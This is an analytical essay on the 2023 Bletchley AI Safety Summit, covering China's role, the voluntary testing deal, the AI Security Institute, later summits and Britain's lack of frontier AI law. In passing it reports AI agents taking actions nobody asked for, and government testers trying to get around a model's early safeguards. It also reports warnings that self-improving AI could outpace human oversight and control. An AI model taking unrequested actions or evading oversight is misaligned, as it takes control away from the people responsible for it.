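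Parts of the speech served Chinese interests more directly. Wu said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. In Henshall's *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023), a TIME article, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took this as a reference to the American chip controls. Wu also called for AI to be available to the public "on open source terms", the South China Morning Post reported. On this he was closer to Dowden, who wanted a very high bar for restricting open models, than to many Western safety researchers.

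China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's statement on frontier AI risk, on the first day.

On the second day, Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and when a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China, Sunak did not answer directly. The Chinese ministry then announced that Wu had been present, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge*. A British spokesperson refused to comment. Wu was probably in Donelan's parallel session, which included China, although the headline suggests that he was in the room with Sunak and the other leaders.

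The agreement on testing models before release came out of Sunak's session. Reuters reported that China did not back it and that the Chinese ministry would not say why. If Wu was in another room, China may never have had the chance to sign.

### What the signature was worth

Sunak told reporters that some people had said he should not invite China, others had said he would never get an agreement with it, and "both were wrong". He was right about the second group, since China signed the declaration. Truss, however, had predicted that China would not keep an agreement, and its signature does not refute that. Her prediction is also hard to test, because the declaration set few specific duties that a country could be shown to have neglected.

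Outside opinion was mostly favourable. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), which had sent someone to Bletchley, called the summit's progress "a major diplomatic achievement", partly because China had attended. The experts TIME interviewed were more divided. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while on bad terms. By contrast, Drexel said that American diplomats had tried to separate shared problems such as climate change and space debris from the wider rivalry with China, but felt that Beijing kept putting the rivalry first. He also thought China might be joining safety talks partly to gain time for its own AI development.

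Wu's attendance shows that China was willing to sign a warning about frontier AI alongside the United States at a time when the two agreed on little else. It cannot settle that argument, because it is not evidence of what Chinese laboratories tested or held back afterwards.

In March 2024 Dowden himself told the Commons that China was responsible for "malicious cyber campaigns" against the Electoral Commission and MPs, and that he would summon the Chinese ambassador, the BBC reported. This was the kind of conduct Truss had in mind. But the attacks on the commission dated from 2021 and 2022, so they are not evidence that China later broke commitments it made at Bletchley.

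China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, it signed the declaration that Britain and the United States refused to sign. It has since begun to build its own forum. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia and Pakistan, agreed with China in July 2026 to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

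## What the summit produced, set against what Dowden had asked for

Within six weeks of Dowden's UN speech, Britain set up the permanent institution he wanted, and it is still running. Britain has not passed the regulation he wanted and, as of December 2026, has no law on frontier AI. He also asked for a shared understanding of the risks, outside testing and frequent meetings. Governments and companies made commitments on all three in November 2023 and have partly kept them. Much of this was already government policy when Dowden spoke, so the match between his requests and the results is weak evidence of his influence.

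### A shared understanding of the risks

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists dangers similar to Dowden's own. The signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also includes Dowden's premise that people do not fully understand what AI models can do and find it hard to predict.

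Getting 28 countries, including China and the United States, to sign the Bletchley Declaration was an achievement, but the declaration does not bind them to anything. Its main verbs are "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". Countries resolved to act on frontier risks "as appropriate" and to write their own policies, which could differ. They encouraged companies to be open, in whatever way suited the context, about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They set no risk thresholds and created no way to check on one another. The only date they gave was 2024, when they hoped to meet again. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

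Participants at Bletchley also agreed less than the declaration's wording suggests. A week later, the technology minister Paul Scully told MPs that participants had held "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The participating countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio with an advisory panel drawn from those countries. This became the International AI Safety Report. An interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report does not recommend policies. The 2025 edition says that some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it is likely, and others think it is fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

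Dowden therefore got a shared account of what experts disagree about. That is less than the "consensus" he had claimed at the UN, but it is more accurate and probably more useful to a minister.

### Testing by outsiders

The testing agreement came out of Sunak's session on 2 November. Dowden had said that companies must not mark their own homework. The UK government (2023) similarly presented the agreement as a move away from leaving responsibility for safety with developers.

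The agreement itself is more cautiously worded. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test new models for abilities that might threaten national security, safety or society, and thought these tests should happen both before and after release. Governments would "plan" to invest in testing and to share results where it was safe. Scully told MPs that the companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, but a reluctant company could interpret "appropriate" narrowly. Nobody specified how early a company had to hand over a model, how much of it the testers could see, or what would follow from a bad result.

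The UK government recorded that governments accepted a role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies present were American, so this gave the US government priority in overseeing tests of their models. The participants added that other governments remained responsible for protecting their own citizens from models used in their countries.

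In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by Politico reports that the AI Safety Institute could not get some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models, Wired-Gov reported. He said the summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit them, and Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, called refusals a breach of it. The agreement's wording makes a breach hard to establish, because a company that gave testers a brief look at a finished model could say it had complied.

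Some companies did much more than the agreement required. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that they had tried to get around early versions of its safeguards. The company changed its defences in response to their findings, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Dowden had argued for this kind of examination, done by outsiders and early enough to change the product.

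A year later Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that people in Britain began to fear that only Washington would review frontier AI.

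Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official who gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said the aim was to secure American systems first.

The Trump administration reversed the decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that, when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed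 about the permanence of any outcome".

In 2024 the MPs had worried about companies refusing to cooperate, but in 2026 the obstacle was another government, which had taken part in the testing agreement under its previous president. Dowden had told the UN that only nation states could settle the most serious national security concerns, but he had not discussed what would happen if two friendly states both wanted to go first.

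### A permanent institution

When the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, its first milestone was to have tests ready for the models companies would release in 2024. The Institute was also supposed to help other countries build their own testing teams, which Dowden had wanted.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. In November 2023 Scully had described its subject as running from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. Kyle wanted it to focus on security threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime, and to leave bias alone. The change removed the work closest to the concerns of the organisations that had protested about present harms before the summit, and brought the institute nearer to the three dangers Dowden had listed in New York.

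The institute still seems to be concerned with loss of control, though its new name might suggest otherwise. In a letter to Parliament about the institute, Kyle cited Bengio's 2025 report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

In April 2026, ministers drew on the institute's analysis of Anthropic's Mythos when they warned business leaders about AI and cyber-attacks, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Its testers have also found AI agents taking actions that nobody had asked for. Stan reported that Bloomberg called the institute the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

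The latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that covers frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The office did not say how much of that would go to the institute.

### Frequent meetings

Dowden wanted governments to meet more than once a year. South Korea hosted the second summit jointly with Britain, and France and India hosted the next two.

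| Place | Month | Name | Time since the previous summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | – |
| Seoul | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 6½ months |
| Paris | February 2025 | AI Action Summit | 9 months |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 12 months |

The summits were held often enough at first, then slowed to one a year. Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027, at least ten months after the New Delhi summit.

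The change of subject matters more than the pace. The Seoul summit was still largely about frontier risk, and it produced a commitment that Bletchley had not. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This partly filled the gap in Dowden's speech about what should follow a bad test result, although each company sets its own level.

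In Paris the hosts put more weight on investment, jobs, access to AI and its energy use. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. That explanation fits Britain's priorities at Bletchley, but outsiders had some reason to doubt it, because the American administration that also refused to sign mainly objected to regulation.

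The Indian organisers based their summit on "people, planet and progress" and assigned safe and trusted AI to one of seven working groups. Narayan, just back from India, told a parliamentary committee that the central question there had been how to treat adoption and innovation "in sync with" trust, security and safety.

Countries with no frontier laboratory have little reason to keep attending talks about other people's models, but they have a strong interest in who benefits from AI, so a broader agenda gives them a reason to stay involved. It also meant that by 2026 the summits were no longer mainly about the risks that Dowden had wanted more frequent meetings to address.

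### Rules that keep pace

The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, came five days after the summit and did not include an AI bill. The omission was deliberate. Sunak had said in October that Britain would not rush to regulate, and had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Dowden, his deputy, had wanted rules sooner when he spoke at the UN.

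The two positions are compatible if "rules" can include voluntary ones. Otherwise the government was doing what Dowden had warned against. Scully promised a full response to the consultation on AI regulation by the end of 2023, but it came out in February 2024. In it, ministers accepted that they might eventually need binding requirements for the most capable models, but put off introducing them.

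Labour promised more in its 2024 manifesto, which committed the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). A year after the election, an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that approach, a medical regulator would check a diagnostic tool, for example, but no regulator would be responsible for the general-purpose model underneath it, where Dowden had said the danger lay.

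Pressure for a law has grown since then. In June 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, considered the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026). A parliamentarian also asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face (UK Parliament).

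On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

On 18 November, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which found that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It listed ten gaps, including that the state cannot demand access to a model, require a company to report an incident or stop a release, and has not defined how much risk is acceptable. The government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill is mainly about defending computer systems, so it would close few of these gaps.

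Sunak's reason for waiting applied better to some laws than to others. A 2023 statute listing forbidden capabilities would probably have become outdated, but a power to examine a model before its release in Britain is most useful when nobody can predict what the model can do. Even so, in September 2026 such a power could have left Anthropic with a British legal duty that conflicted with an American request, and the company might have kept the model out of Britain.

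### Was the summit a success?

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, made the best case for the summit in an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government. He conceded that the declaration and the testing agreement were "relatively thin on detail". He thought the word "summit" had led people to expect a binding deal from what was really a conference. He compared the event with the realistic alternative, no meeting at all. Governments and companies had not had such a conversation while the internet was being built, and in his view people still suffer cyber-attacks every day as a result. After Bletchley, at least, a group of officials and companies had future meetings to prepare for.

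Martin had reservations too. He thought that countries such as Nigeria and Brazil would not follow an Anglo-American lead for long, and that the largest companies might welcome regulation because it kept out competitors. He also feared that talk of extinction would draw effort away from ordinary security failures, as warnings of a "Cyber 9/11" once had.

Critics of the voluntary approach can accept most of this and still think that Bletchley failed at the crucial point. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". If the institute has full access to a model and concludes that it is dangerous, but the company disagrees, Britain still lets the company decide whether to release it.

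On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they were "highly uncertain". AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and the directors saw evidence that this was speeding up development. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

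The newspaper also says the letter stated that AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), those words were the Prime Minister's own. He said them to MPs the day after the letter was dated, just after reading out a more hesitant passage from it.

The letter is strong evidence that Dowden's fifth request has failed. He wanted guardrails to keep pace with the technology, and the government's own experts doubt that they will. The letter does not prove that a law in 2023 would have changed this. The companies furthest ahead are mostly American, and the directors were worried partly about a lack of scientific knowledge, which a law cannot supply. But a law could have given the state a way to slow a release while scientists caught up.

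The letter also supports Martin. Burnham could get a frank technical judgement from people who work for the government instead of having to rely on the companies' own accounts. He gave "credit to Rishi Sunak" for establishing the institute, which he told the MPs was "a global asset". That praise carries some weight because it comes from a political opponent. But Dowden asked for more than a body that can warn ministers, and the critics have the stronger argument about the powers to act on a warning.

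Burnham's proposals resemble Dowden's. Burnham wants people to be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, developers to tell governments and the public about risks, and independent experts to check how companies manage those risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. His other principle is that AI should be a force for good. He hopes to turn these principles into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

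For now, Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, so their cooperation is still voluntary. Byrne asked him whether the companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about its safety work. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories had told him intervention was needed. G20 leaders are not due to meet under the British presidency until November 2027, and he acknowledged the world could not wait that long.
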